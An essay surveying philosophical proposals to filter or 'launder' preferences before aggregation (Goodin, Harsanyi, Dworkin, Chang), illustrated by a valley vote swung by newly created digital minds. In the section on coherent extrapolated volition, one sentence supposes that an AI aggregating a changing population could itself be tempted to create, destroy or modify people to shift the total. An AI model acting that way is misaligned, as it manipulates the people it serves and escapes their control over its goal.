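# Filtering preferences before they are aggregated: preference laundering, adaptive preferences and preferences made by design

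## Why anyone would filter preferences before adding them up

Aggregation means combining many individuals' preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Election officials do this when they count ballots, and economists do it when they add up how much a new road is worth to each household. Social choice theory, the formal study of aggregation, usually starts from whatever preferences people happen to have. Some philosophers and economists instead propose a preference filter, a rule that deletes, discounts or replaces some preferences before or during aggregation. In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Goodin (1995) uses "laundering" to mean refusing to count certain classes of preferences. He finds forerunners as far back as Rousseau, who excluded each citizen's "particular will" from the general will.

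The case for filtering preferences is that adding them up at face value lets cruelty, past deprivation and other people's persuasion affect the outcome. As Goodin points out, someone who has only the totals cannot tell whether a starving man's satisfaction comes from a meal or from cruelty. Comparing people raises a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar, and suggests that it may be unfair to treat the two as equally well off. The first person may have learned to want little because little was ever available. Other wants exist because an advertiser or a parent worked to produce them.

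### A vote on a valley

A hundred people have to decide what happens to a valley. Sixty want it left wild, forty want it built on, and all of them care equally strongly. Under majority rule the valley stays wild. A faction among the forty then creates new minds that want the valley built on just as strongly. Twenty new minds tie the vote at sixty each. A twenty-first makes it sixty-one to sixty, and the valley is built on even though none of the original hundred has changed their mind.

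No present-day election works like this, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take the possibility seriously for minds that run as software. Such minds could be copied quickly and exactly, and a designer could choose what they want. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

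The standard theory of voting offers little protection against the twenty-first mind, because it takes the list of voters as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines an aggregation rule as a function from the votes of a fixed set of individuals to a decision, so majority rule among 100 voters is a different function from majority rule among 121. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds positively when voters switch to an option. Majority rule meets all four conditions with 100 voters and with 121, and none of the conditions concerns who may join.

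The faction did not cheat in any sense that voting theory recognises. Theorists call a rule strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, a rule that accepts every ranking and always picks a single winner cannot be strategy-proof unless one voter dictates the outcome. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, however, so the valley vote already has this protection. A person who wants the valley wild but votes to build on it only helps the builders. The faction wins without any false ballots, because each new mind votes for what it wants.

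Using a voting rule that is hard to manipulate would not help either. Some rules resist strategic voting in practice because a voter needs detailed knowledge of everyone else's preferences, and a lot of computation, to find the most useful lie. The valley faction needs to know only the margin of twenty, and it can make a few extra minds in case it has miscounted.

The new minds' wish is an engineered preference, meaning that someone other than its holder deliberately designed it. More specifically, it is a strategically designed preference, because the designer's aim was to change the result of an aggregation. It is still a preference. Shulman and Bostrom note that if preferences are simply part of the best explanation of how a goal-directed system behaves, then digital minds could have them whether or not machines can be conscious. Some theorists count a want only if its holder also wants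 to have it, and Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet that requirement too. So if there is a good objection to the sixty-one votes, it cannot be that twenty-one of them are fake.

### Two weights

The town could restore the old result by barring the new minds from the vote. It could also admit them and give no weight to their wish about the valley. These are very different things to do to someone, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *i* stand for an individual, *k* for one of that individual's preferences, and *x* for an option:

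T(*x*) = Σᵢ sᵢ × [ Σₖ wᵢₖ × uᵢₖ(*x*) ]

The term uᵢₖ(*x*) is how strongly preference *k* of individual *i* favours option *x*. The preference weight, wᵢₖ, is how much that preference counts, and the standing weight, sᵢ, is how much the individual counts. If an individual's standing weight is zero, none of their preferences add to the total. The option with the larger total wins. In the unfiltered valley vote, every s and every w equals 1, and each u equals 1 for the option a voter wants and 0 for the other, so T(build) = 40 + 21 = 61 and T(wild) = 60.

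A filter changes the preference weights and may leave standing unchanged. Suppose the town sets w to one half for the new minds' wish about the valley. Their twenty-one votes then count as 10.5, which brings the builders to 50.5, and the valley stays wild. A faction that could make enough additional minds would still win. Setting s to one half would give the same total, so no one could tell from the valley vote alone which weight the town had changed.

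A second vote can show the difference between deleting the new minds' wish about the valley and setting their standing to zero. Suppose the town next considers switching the minds off every winter to save electricity. Of the original hundred people, fifty-five are in favour and forty-five against, and all twenty-one minds are against. If the town had deleted only their wish about the valley, the minds would still have full standing in this vote, and the proposal would fail by sixty-six to fifty-five. If it had set their standing to zero, the proposal would pass by fifty-five to forty-five. Someone who finds the valley result outrageous may still be unwilling to accept the minds being switched off every winter.

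The philosopher Shelly Kagan, cited by Shulman and Bostrom, also separates the two quantities. He holds that the moral weight of an interest, such as the interest in avoiding a certain amount of suffering, depends on both the interest and the moral status of the being that has it. In his account, status can come in degrees and varies with psychological capacities. The standing weight above is more general, since a town might base it on anything, including citizenship or age.

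A well-known argument for using a weighted sum comes from a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, restates it for an AI that acts for a group. If every person and the AI make choices under risk in a consistent way, the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and there is at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees, then the AI must act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't support weighting everyone equally. If a filter deletes a preference that every member holds, the filtered sum can favour an option that every member likes less. The post calls it a little ridiculous for a group to reject what all its members prefer. A defender of filters has to reply that some unanimous preferences, such as a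 shared taste for tormenting outsiders, should be rejected.

### What a filter does, and what triggers it

Deleting a preference means giving it zero weight. For example, when flatmates vote on whether to allow smoking on the balcony, one who is trying to quit might ask the others to ignore his cravings. They would then count only his other preferences. Goodin regards this kind of deletion as fully consistent with respect for preferences, because the smoker himself prefers that his cravings not count.

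Discounting a preference is milder than excluding it. Parents choosing between two flats may give half weight to a small child's strong preference for the one with the red door, so that it decides the matter if the flats are otherwise equal but doesn't outweigh a shorter commute.

Replacing a preference means setting its weight to zero and entering a different preference for the same person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference page, gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you believe your friend would have asked for it had they known. Replacing a preference, unlike deleting it, requires a judgment about what the person would want instead.

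Filters also differ in what triggers them. A content test depends on what the person wants. Suppose the staff of an office vote on where to hold their annual dinner, and one man votes for the seafood restaurant because a colleague he dislikes is allergic to shellfish. An organiser who throws out his vote because he wants to exclude someone is applying a content test. Besides malicious wants, some theorists would also ignore wants they consider unreasonable. The stock example, which Shulman and Bostrom repeat, is a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns.

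Another employee votes for the canteen because she has learned, after years on a tight budget, not to hope for anything better. If the organiser gives her vote less weight for that reason, he applies an origin test, which depends on how the preference arose. There is nothing wrong with wanting to eat in a canteen, and a colleague who likes the food there would pass the test.

The owner of a pizzeria has spent the week before the vote handing out free slices at the office door, and several people now sincerely love his pizza. A purpose test depends on why someone created a preference, so it would filter out these votes because he was trying to win the booking. If he had given away the same slices at a street fair, with no vote coming up, the test would let the resulting preferences count. An origin test that objected to free samples would filter them out in both cases.

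Each test breaks one of May's conditions, at least in a vote between two options. Suppose the town applies a content test and halves every vote for building. If the original figures were reversed, so that sixty people wanted to build and forty wanted the valley wild, the sixty would count as thirty and lose. The test therefore treats the two options unequally. Origin and purpose tests treat the voters unequally. If a created mind and one of the original hundred swapped ballots, the totals could change even though the number of ballots on each side stayed the same. Breaking one of the conditions can be reasonable, but anyone who proposes a filter should give a reason for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions juries, which treat conviction and acquittal unequally because they presume innocence.

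### Whose good the filter serves

Paternalism means overriding what a person wants for that person's own good. Goodin takes a standard case from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in which a driver fully understands the risks of the road and still refuses to fasten his seat belt. Dworkin predicts that the refusal will turn out to be inconsistent with the driver's own plans and commitments, though the driver may disagree. Goodin concludes that a decision-maker may replace the stated preference with the deeper one that those plans and commitments reflect.

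Under this definition, whether overriding a preference is paternalistic depends on the reason for doing it. Discarding the vote of the man who wants his allergic colleague kept away isn't paternalistic, because it protects the colleague. Discounting the created minds' wish about the valley isn't paternalistic either, if the point is to protect the sixty. It would be paternalistic if the town did it because the minds are better off without a wish their makers gave them.

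Replacement carries this risk most often. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) uses "volition" to mean what a person would want under better conditions, and he grades replacements by their distance from the person's present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained. At a medium distance, agreement would take long education and argument. At a long distance, the present self would find the result incomprehensible. He argues that friends should keep to short distances, because people are bad at this kind of guesswork and too fond of meddling. If his imaginary Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", he thinks that settles the matter between humans. He thinks different precautions apply to a superhuman AI.

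### An AI that serves a whole population

That exception matters because Yudkowsky's proposal is about what such an AI should aim at. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together, and would act where those idealized wishes agree. Agreement grows with the number of people who share a wish and with the wish's strength and clarity, so a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one of 60 percent. A designer of minds could choose how many to create and make their wishes strong and clear, and so shift the result. Yudkowsky starts from humanity's billions "as they exist today", and Arbital likewise refers to "currently existing humans", which excludes later additions at first. He would, however, let the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend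 membership in a later round, possibly to chimpanzees. The Less Wrong post on Harsanyi's theorem points out that if an AI adds up the preferences of a changing population, people (and possibly the AI itself) have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to shift the total. A permanently closed list would remove the incentive to create new members, but it would also leave out every child born after its date.

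## Goodin's case for laundering preferences

In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin asks which of people's preferences to count in an aggregation, without excluding anyone. He published the essay in 1986, in a collection on the foundations of social choice theory, and reprinted it in 1995. He defends utilitarianism and other theories that he calls want-regarding, meaning that they judge a state of affairs by how well it satisfies what people want. Ideal-regarding theories also apply standards that the people concerned may not share.

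Critics often attack want-regarding theories with examples of cruelty. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells one from the economist Amartya Sen about a society with two members, one rich and one poor. The government could either move some of the rich person's wealth to the poor one or let the poor person torture the rich one, which the poor person would enjoy. Suppose, for illustration, that either policy raises the poor person's utility from 2 to 7 and lowers the rich person's from 8 to 5, so the total rises from 10 to 12. Welfarism holds that only amounts of utility matter, so a welfarist has to call the two policies equally good.

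Sen concluded that decision-makers need information besides utilities, and people usually supply it in the form of rights, such as a right not to be tortured. Goodin thinks this retreat from utility to rights is premature. A person's utilities include facts about why he wants something, what else he wants and how his wants bear on one another, and theorists discard these facts when they reduce him to a ranking of options. Chang notes the point but keeps Sen's terminology. The disagreement is partly about words, since the two policies still produce the same totals. Goodin's substantive claim is that a utilitarian can find reasons for ignoring the torturer's pleasure by examining people's wants more closely, without bringing in an ideal from elsewhere.

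### Filtering inputs and filtering outputs

Suppose a town is choosing a site for a swimming pool, and many voters dislike a minority who live by the river. A right of equal access would be an output filter, which rules out an option regardless of how preferences add up. It would stop the council from building a pool that excludes the minority. An input filter would leave the voters' dislike out when their preferences are added up. Goodin thinks most existing rights are output filters, and he finds few if any working examples of input filters.

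The two filters would differ even if the council applied both before the vote. If it struck out the exclusive pool in advance, hostile voters could still vote to put the pool as far from the river as possible. The council could then strike out every distant site, but this would also block residents who prefer a distant site because the land is cheap. Goodin argues generally that a bad preference can still affect the choice among the options an output filter leaves, and that a wider filter blocks good preferences as well.

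Goodin has two complaints about relying on rights. One is that it's hard to say what they should protect. A rule protecting only actions that affect nobody else would protect nothing, because every action affects somebody else. John Stuart Mill instead protected actions that don't harm the interests of others that law or custom treats as rights. That is circular if the aim is to work out which rights people should have. Goodin finds it more plausible that rights protect people's freedom to form and pursue their own projects, out of respect for them as persons.

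His other complaint is about respect, since people show disrespect through their attitudes and motives as well as their actions. In the pool case, a right of access keeps the minority from being excluded, but the council has already treated the hostile votes as a reason like any other. Goodin thinks this humiliates the minority even though they can use the pool. He would still keep output filters as a backup.

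A critic could reply that an official who counts a spiteful ballot doesn't endorse the spite. This reply is stronger for ballots than for utilities, because an official who counts ballots is following a procedure, while one who adds up satisfactions treats each one as a benefit.

In the valley vote, an output filter would make the valley a permanent reserve. That would stop the new minds, but it would also bind the original hundred if they later changed their minds. An input filter aimed only at the new minds' wish would leave the hundred free to decide, so it suits the problem better if anyone can justify it.

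### Grounds inside the person

Goodin offers five grounds for ignoring a preference. The least controversial is that people's choices may not reflect their preferences. People choose without full information, without knowing what they will want later, or because of how the question was framed. An employee may tick the first pension plan on a form only because it is listed first. Goodin admits there may be something fishy about pushing people into better private bargains than they chose. He thinks it would be even fishier to use a misleading choice in a collective decision when officials could learn more accurately what people prefer, for instance by asking them.

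Behavioural economists have since made a practice of reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises this practice for assuming that each person contains a rational agent whose preferences can be recovered. That worry doesn't arise in the valley case, because the faction can tell its minds everything about the valley and ask them directly, and they will still say that they want it built on. This ground for laundering would apply only to a mind that someone had deceived, perhaps by telling it that building would prevent a flood.

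Goodin's next reason for laundering preferences is reciprocal forbearance. Much of ordinary morality consists of bargains in which each person gives up chances to gain at other people's expense because the others do the same. People could make similar bargains about preferences, each agreeing that his wishes about his neighbours' private lives won't count in return for their wishes about his not counting. Goodin later compares this to voters who don't punish their representative for accepting a national budget that spends some of the money outside their district. He allows the bargain about preferences to be hypothetical.

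The two original factions in the valley might well agree not to make voters, since each could otherwise respond to the other's new minds by making more of its own. That agreement would restrain the makers but wouldn't give anyone a reason to ignore minds that already exist. On Goodin's terms, those minds would themselves have to gain from a bargain that ignored their wish about the valley. A mind that cared about other things might accept if, in exchange, the town ignored the wish of fifty-five residents to switch it off every winter. A designer who foresaw this could make the mind care more about the valley than about anything the town could offer, so that it would refuse.

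People also have explicit preferences about their own preferences, as did the smoker who asked his flatmates to ignore his cravings. Goodin would give such a wish priority, because the person himself supplies the standard. He acknowledges a difficulty that he takes from the philosopher Martin Hollis. If preferences differ only in strength, there is no reason for a weak wish about one's cravings to override a strong craving. To explain why it should, Goodin has to appeal to people's self-image and self-respect, or to a distinction between what a person values and what merely moves him.

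A designer can satisfy this ground by giving each mind both the wish to build on the valley and the wish to keep wanting to. If the designer forgot the second wish, the minds might come to regret the first, and the town could then ignore it with their approval, but a careful designer would avoid this.

Of his grounds for laundering preferences, Goodin works hardest on implicit preference. He thinks that a person's central commitments can imply preferences that the person denies having, as with Gerald Dworkin's driver who won't wear a seat belt. Dworkin reasons that anyone would want certain goods, such as health, to pursue their own good, whatever they take that to be.

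Goodin applies the same reasoning to sadists, using Hegel's paradox of the master and the slave. A master who treats his slave as a thing can't get recognition from him, and Goodin quotes a comparison with a nation that receives diplomatic recognition from its own colony. According to Goodin, a sadist enjoys humiliating a man only because other people acknowledge that the man has more dignity than a dog. If public policy reduced men to the level of dogs, kicking a man would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. The sadist's pleasure therefore implies a preference for public policy that respects his victims' dignity. Goodin concludes that officials should act on this preference even while the sadist demands the opposite.

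Goodin's argument covers only some sadists. A sadist who simply enjoys causing pain would be content to hurt a dog instead. Even a sadist who needs society to respect his victim could consistently want a single exception for himself, so Goodin has shown at most that this sadist should want the general policy of respect to survive.

The colony comparison also fits the valley faction. The builders want the valley built on, and votes from minds made to agree with them achieve that, even though such votes would be worthless as proof that the town agreed. The minds' wish also need not clash with anything else they care about. Dworkin could count on a clash because the driver already had commitments that an accident would damage, but a designer can choose a mind's other commitments so that they fit the wish about the valley, or even depend on it.

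### A test for consistency

Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, observed that the debate had produced no convincing method of laundering, and they proposed a test that people could apply to themselves. The test separates a person's tastes from two kinds of values: her views about which outcomes are acceptable and her views about how society should combine people's tastes. She imagines that everyone shares her taste, combines the tastes by the method she approves of, and checks whether she can accept the outcome.

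The opening example is Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration but employs an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. If everyone shared Bob's taste in babysitters, respecting those tastes would produce the open borders he votes against.

The test can be applied to utilities, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a woman believes that society should maximise total happiness and also dislikes inequality, but each additional coin adds more to her happiness than the last. Let her happiness equal the square of the number of coins she has. If two people with this taste split ten coins equally, total happiness is 25 + 25 = 50. If one of them takes all ten, it is 100. Maximising total happiness therefore favours the inequality she dislikes, so she has to change either her taste or her values. Gravel and colleagues concede that their test can't tell her which of these to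 change, or which new taste to adopt.

The valley minds would pass easily. If everyone shared their wish, everyone would vote to build, and minds that approve of majority rule and like the result would find nothing to correct.

### Why anyone adds preferences up

Goodin's fifth ground excludes preferences that conflict with the reason for aggregating preferences at all, whether or not their holders would accept the exclusion. He takes his example from John Harsanyi, who held that a decision-maker satisfies other people's wants out of human sympathy and that sympathy can't oblige her to help sadists, however many there are. Goodin sees a parallel in Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. If a society respects choices because it values freedom, that gives it no reason to respect a choice to give freedom up. He also stresses that nobody loses their place in the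 decision. In the notation used for the valley vote, the sadist's preference weight for cruelty falls to zero while his standing weight stays at one.

Sympathy gives the town no reason to ignore the new minds. Wanting houses in a valley isn't cruel, and a sympathetic official would be as sorry to disappoint a created mind as anyone else. But the town may hold votes for a reason other than sympathy. If votes are meant to give each side no more influence than its members warrant, a faction that can manufacture members defeats that purpose.

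Goodin doesn't discuss such a case, and extending his argument this way raises two difficulties. First, the objection is to what the faction did, so the filter would be a purpose test, even though the want itself is harmless. Second, if the underlying value is an equal say for every resident, the minds can claim that too, since they now live in the town.

### Laundering one's own preferences

Goodin argues that people launder their own preferences when they have to decide together, so officials may not have to do all the filtering. He thinks each person has several preference orderings, some selfish and some public-spirited, and that the setting determines which one the person acts on. He doesn't mean that discussion uncovers people's true interests. Someone who sees himself as a citizen will feel bound to argue as one, and some arguments that are powerful in private can't be made in a public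 forum.

Voting itself supplies another reason. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a purely selfish person wouldn't bother to vote. People who vote anyway must have some other motive, and Goodin suggests they are taking a moral stand.

His most vivid evidence comes from village meetings in Thailand, which the anthropologist Jack Bilmes described in 1979. Villagers said in advance how they would vote on public works projects, but many of the eventual votes were different. Community-oriented values became more important as the discussions went on. Goodin gives no figures, and villagers voting in front of their neighbours could equally have changed their votes to avoid standing out.

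Goodin adds some evidence from elections. Voters tend to re-elect governments after prosperous years, but they respond more to the national economy than to their own finances. He admits that the researchers who found this explained it differently than he does.

His example of time-discounting shows how far private and public views can diverge. A person may value a future benefit less because she might die before it arrives. Goodin reports that, on mid-century life tables, the risk of death justified a discount of about 0.4 percent a year for a forty-year-old American and 2.15 percent for an Indian of the same age. At those rates, held constant, a benefit thirty years away keeps about 89 percent of its value for the American and 53 percent for the Indian. This reason for discounting doesn't apply when a society plans a dam or a forest, because the society isn't expected to die. Goodin thinks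 citizens already recognise this, because they vote for projects whose benefits will arrive only after their own deaths.

Elster, in *The Market and the Forum*, describes Goodin's proposal as filtering by self-censorship. He agrees that a speaker in a public debate can't argue for a policy just because it benefits him. But he points out that this shows only that the speaker has to profess concern for the common good. To show that the speaker's preferences change, one has to add the psychological claim that people can't keep faking concern for others without coming to feel it.

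Elster raises several doubts about how well public talk works. Groups can reinforce their members' biases, and people may change their real preferences to match the majority. A group that stands to profit from a policy may sincerely come to believe that the policy is the only way to serve everyone. His example is the economic theory behind the early Reagan administration.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin*, later studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. This weakens the idea that speaking in public is the main cause of such changes, although it is compatible with the idea that people think differently once they take on the role of citizen. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer and colleagues later argued that people who reason poorly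 alone can reason well together in the right setting.

Self-laundering would do little about the valley. The new minds could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the town needs homes. A designer who expected a public debate would have good reason to give them public-spirited motives.

### What officials could do

Some bad preferences survive public debate. One example Goodin mentions is "principled malevolence", ill will that a person would openly defend as a matter of principle. To deal with such preferences, he wants institutions that give officials room to set mistaken demands aside, while voters keep the power to remove the officials. When officials set aside someone's demands on one of the four grounds that appeal to the person's own preferences, he expects that person to be grateful eventually, so elections held afterwards would be a sufficient check.

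More concretely, Goodin proposes changing the rules of legislative debate. The British House of Commons forbids disrespectful use of the monarch's name, and members of the American Congress may not speak disparagingly of any state of the Union. Goodin would extend these courtesies to citizens and groups of citizens, so that nobody in the chamber could justify a bill in openly racist terms. He concedes that racist bills could still pass and that their sponsors could boast about their motives outside. He calls the result a polite fiction, but thinks it is worth having because symbols and gestures do much to confer dignity or take it away.

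Ronald Dworkin had objected that legislators who ignored their constituents' preferences about other people would lose their seats. Goodin answers that representatives could keep quiet about such preferences and still vote exactly as their constituents wish. This falls well short of the input filter he set out to defend, because the preferences still affect the outcome at full strength and are only kept out of the official record.

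Neither device would give much help to the sixty people who want to save the valley. The new minds would never be grateful to an official who overrode a wish they fully endorse, and the builders' sixty-one votes could remove that official. A debating rule might stop the faction from boasting in the chamber about why it made the minds, but the vote would still be sixty-one to sixty. Goodin recognises that any limit on majority rule depends on the majority's acquiescence, since voters can replace politicians and amend constitutions. He is encouraged that constitutional rights with little popular support have met so few serious demands for repeal.

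Part of his explanation is that people accept limits on their own preferences in return for limits on everyone else's. But he concedes that this can't explain rules protecting permanent minorities, because the majority will never need those minorities' forbearance. Majorities that tolerate such rules must have absorbed moral principles. He also concedes, after his five grounds, that if a society wants to launder preferences more thoroughly than internal reasons allow, it will have to fall back on ideal-regarding principles. One such principle for the valley would be that nobody may gain control of a shared decision by creating the people who make it. The twenty-one minds might reject it, and their own preferences need not commit them to accepting it.

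## Excluding hostile preferences and preferences about other people

Goodin borrowed his fifth ground from John Harsanyi, who had proposed his own filter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, of the seat-belt case) proposed a wider one. Both Harsanyi and Ronald Dworkin filter preferences by their content.

Both filters answer a standard objection to utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the total satisfaction they produce. In a version by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Chang quotes, most citizens of a country dislike a small minority so much that merely knowing of its presence upsets them. If the majority is large enough and its prejudice strong enough, removing the minority would increase total satisfaction.

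### Harsanyi and ill will

Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum of utility. He argued that one person's preferences make a claim on others only because people owe one another goodwill, and that goodwill cannot require anyone to help satisfy a malicious preference.

Harsanyi wrote that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". Suppose a shopkeeper asks the council to move a bus stop closer to his house, and also asks it to refuse a rival's licence because he enjoys seeing the man fail. The council should weigh the first request like anyone else's and disregard the second.

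This exclusion is separate from Harsanyi's other correction, which replaces mistaken preferences with the "true" ones people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully. Harsanyi would exclude a sadist's cruel preferences even if the sadist were well informed and still held them after careful reasoning.

Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, argues against a simpler justification for the exclusion, that cruel pleasure does the sadist no good. He imagines a decent person who is sickened by a public torture session, a sadist who watches and enjoys it, and an equally hardened sadist who walks past without noticing. Law grants that the decent person may have the best life. But the sadist who watched seems better off than the one who missed it, since their characters are the same and only one of them got any pleasure.

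Harsanyi's argument is compatible with this. In a passage Chang quotes, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon says that excluding a preference may simply mean that society has no duty to satisfy it, without implying that satisfying it would be bad for the person.

In another of Law's examples, two superheroes catch the same criminals and cause them the same unavoidable pain, but only one enjoys causing it. An ordinary utilitarian has to judge the sadistic superhero's world better because it contains more pleasure. With Harsanyi's filter, the two worlds are equally good.

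The filter is harder to apply to milder feelings. A voter might support a tax on yachts because he envies their owners or because he wants the money spent on hospitals, and he may not know which motive is stronger. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory general theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major advance, but he didn't claim to have one.

### Why a discount is not enough

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended adding up preferences without filtering out hostile ones. He admitted that if Nazis' desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh the suffering involved, utilitarianism would require officials to satisfy it, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. Chang replies that the desire doesn't have to be intense if enough people share it.

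Suppose a policy of persecution gives each supporter a satisfaction of 1 and each victim a loss of 1,000. The unfiltered total favours persecution once there are more than 1,000 supporters for each victim. If officials count hostile satisfaction at a tenth of its strength, the threshold rises to 10,000 supporters per victim, and at a hundredth it rises to 100,000. A city with two million supporters and ten victims exceeds even that threshold. In general, if g is each supporter's gain, L is each victim's loss and w is the weight on hostile satisfaction, the weighted total favours persecution when the ratio of supporters to victims exceeds L / (w × g). Only a weight of zero rules this out at every ratio, so Chang concludes that a liberal theory has to exclude such preferences entirely.

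His argument applies to discounts that multiply each preference by a fixed factor. A rule could instead cap the combined weight of all the hostile preferences, for instance at the weight of one victim's loss. That would stop a large hostile group from overwhelming a victim by numbers, but hostility could still decide a close question. Chang thinks close questions are the realistic cases. Persecution may be rare, but dislike of foreigners could easily tip an otherwise balanced calculation about trade barriers or immigration.

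Hare also hoped that refusing to satisfy hateful desires would lead people to give them up, which would raise total satisfaction in the long run. Chang answers that the wrongness of genocide shouldn't depend on whether its supporters can change.

### Dworkin and the two law schools

Dworkin set out his filter in a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books about two rejected law school applicants. In the 1940s the University of Texas turned away a black man named Sweatt because state law reserved its law school for white students. Decades later the University of Washington turned away DeFunis, whose marks would have won him a place if he had belonged to one of the minorities it favoured. Dworkin thought only Texas had wronged its applicant, and he needed a principle that distinguished the two cases.

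But Texas could also have claimed to be serving the community. Even officials with no prejudices of their own might have reasoned that commercial law firms would lose clients if they hired black lawyers, or that former students would stop giving money to an integrated school. Dworkin found it plausible that preferences in postwar Texas favoured segregation on balance, even when weighted by strength. Someone who only adds up preferences would then have had to approve of segregation.

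He answered by dividing preferences into two kinds. Personal preferences are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while external preferences are about which goods or opportunities other people get. A white applicant's preference for segregation is personal if he wants it because it improves his own chance of a place, and external if he wants it because he despises black people. Many people have both preferences at once.

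Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Adding up preferences seems fair to him because each person's chance of getting what they want depends on how much they want it and how many others compete for the same resources. If the total includes external preferences, that chance also depends on how much other people respect or like them. If citizens who aren't ill want scarce medicine to go to white patients, sick black patients will lose out because of what others think of them, even when they need the medicine more.

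Preferences that favour other people raise the same problem as hostile ones. In Dworkin's example, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Suppose forty people want to swim, forty-five want to go to plays, and fifteen would use neither but admire athletes and so support the pool. If the town counts everyone, the pool wins fifty-five to forty-five. If it counts only people who would use what they are voting for, the theatre wins forty-five to forty. Dworkin called the first method a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from the preference of an admirer.

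Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences can be impossible to separate. A white student who wants white classmates is expressing a preference about his own company, but he often has it because he holds black people in contempt. Dworkin thought that in a place as prejudiced as postwar Texas, the law firms' business, the former students' gifts and the students' wishes all depended on prejudice to an extent no official could measure, so no argument from preferences could justify segregation there. The University of Washington, however, could argue that a more equal society is more just whatever people happen to want, which is not a claim about anyone's preferences.

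Dworkin's filter excludes more preferences than Harsanyi's original one, which counted people's special concern for their family and friends. For example, Dworkin's filter would exclude a mother's wish for a good school for her daughter, which Harsanyi's would count. Harsanyi later accepted the wider exclusion.

A reader of the essay objected that support for welfare programmes and charity also consists of external preferences. Dworkin replied, in The New York Review of Books that July, that such preferences can be admirable and that nobody could be a liberal without some of them. But he argued that their popularity isn't a reason for a policy. A welfare programme can be justified by the needs of the people it helps or by an argument about fairness, and in his view it is no less justified when most people dislike it.

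Elections can't filter out external preferences, because a ballot doesn't show which part of a voter's preference is external. Dworkin proposed rights as a substitute. A right takes decisions away from the majority in areas such as speech and sexual relations, where the majority's decision is likely to rest on what it thinks of other people's lives.

### Double counting or undercounting

According to Chang, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered the charge of double counting by arguing that ignoring external preferences is undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who have them. The pool vote illustrates his point. The fifteen admirers of athletes cast one ballot each, just as the swimmers did, but the filter discards the admirers' ballots.

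Dworkin answered that "double counting" only summarised his argument, which was that utilitarianism can't be neutral about a preference that contradicts its own premise. His example was a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism weighs everyone's preferences on the same scale. An official who accepts that premise has to regard the Nazi's theory as false and oppose it, rather than treat his wish as one more taste to satisfy.

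Chang accepts Dworkin's distinction but not this defence of it. One of his objections is that it would exclude too many wishes, since it rules out those based on any rival political theory, including John Rawls's egalitarian theory. Counting such wishes also involves no strict contradiction. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think principles of fairness are mistaken, yet they would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste. Chang calls their position awkward because it turns the official into a kind of pollster, who may have to make some people worse off to satisfy a theory she believes is wrong.

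The defence also covers too few cases, because some partial wishes don't rest on a theory. A man may be happier when people like himself do well. He isn't claiming that they deserve it, so he isn't contradicting utilitarianism. Chang would exclude his wish for a more general reason. Officials add up preferences to give everyone's interests equal weight, and a wish that consists of caring more about some people than others doesn't belong in that sum. This reasoning brings Dworkin's filter close to Harsanyi's argument about goodwill.

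Whether it answers Hart depends on the reason for adding up preferences. Harsanyi also defended utilitarianism as the principle that self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Chang cites the philosopher Eric Rakowski, who says that utilitarianism gives up this motivating idea if it excludes external preferences. Someone choosing in this way might want her future concerns for other people to count, since she will have them. Chang replies that one can start instead from an observer who has equal concern for everybody, but this gives readers who prefer Harsanyi's starting point no reason to abandon it.

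Chang also excludes fewer preferences than Dworkin, who had suggested excluding even a person's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on an external preference. Chang points out that a planner who ignored this wish would regard an ascetic's frugality as a mistake and try to get him to consume more. The planner would also see no benefit in recycling for people who recycle out of conviction, and would look for ways to make them recycle less. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of an opera singer who performs partly because she enjoys pleasing the audience. If the fee alone wouldn't be enough to make her perform, excluding that enjoyment implies that she shouldn't sing.

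Chang therefore keeps preferences about one's own life, even when they rest on moral or political views, and excludes only preferences about how other people should live or what they should get. For example, a person's moral preference not to come across pornography in the street counts, but his wish that nobody should read it at home does not.

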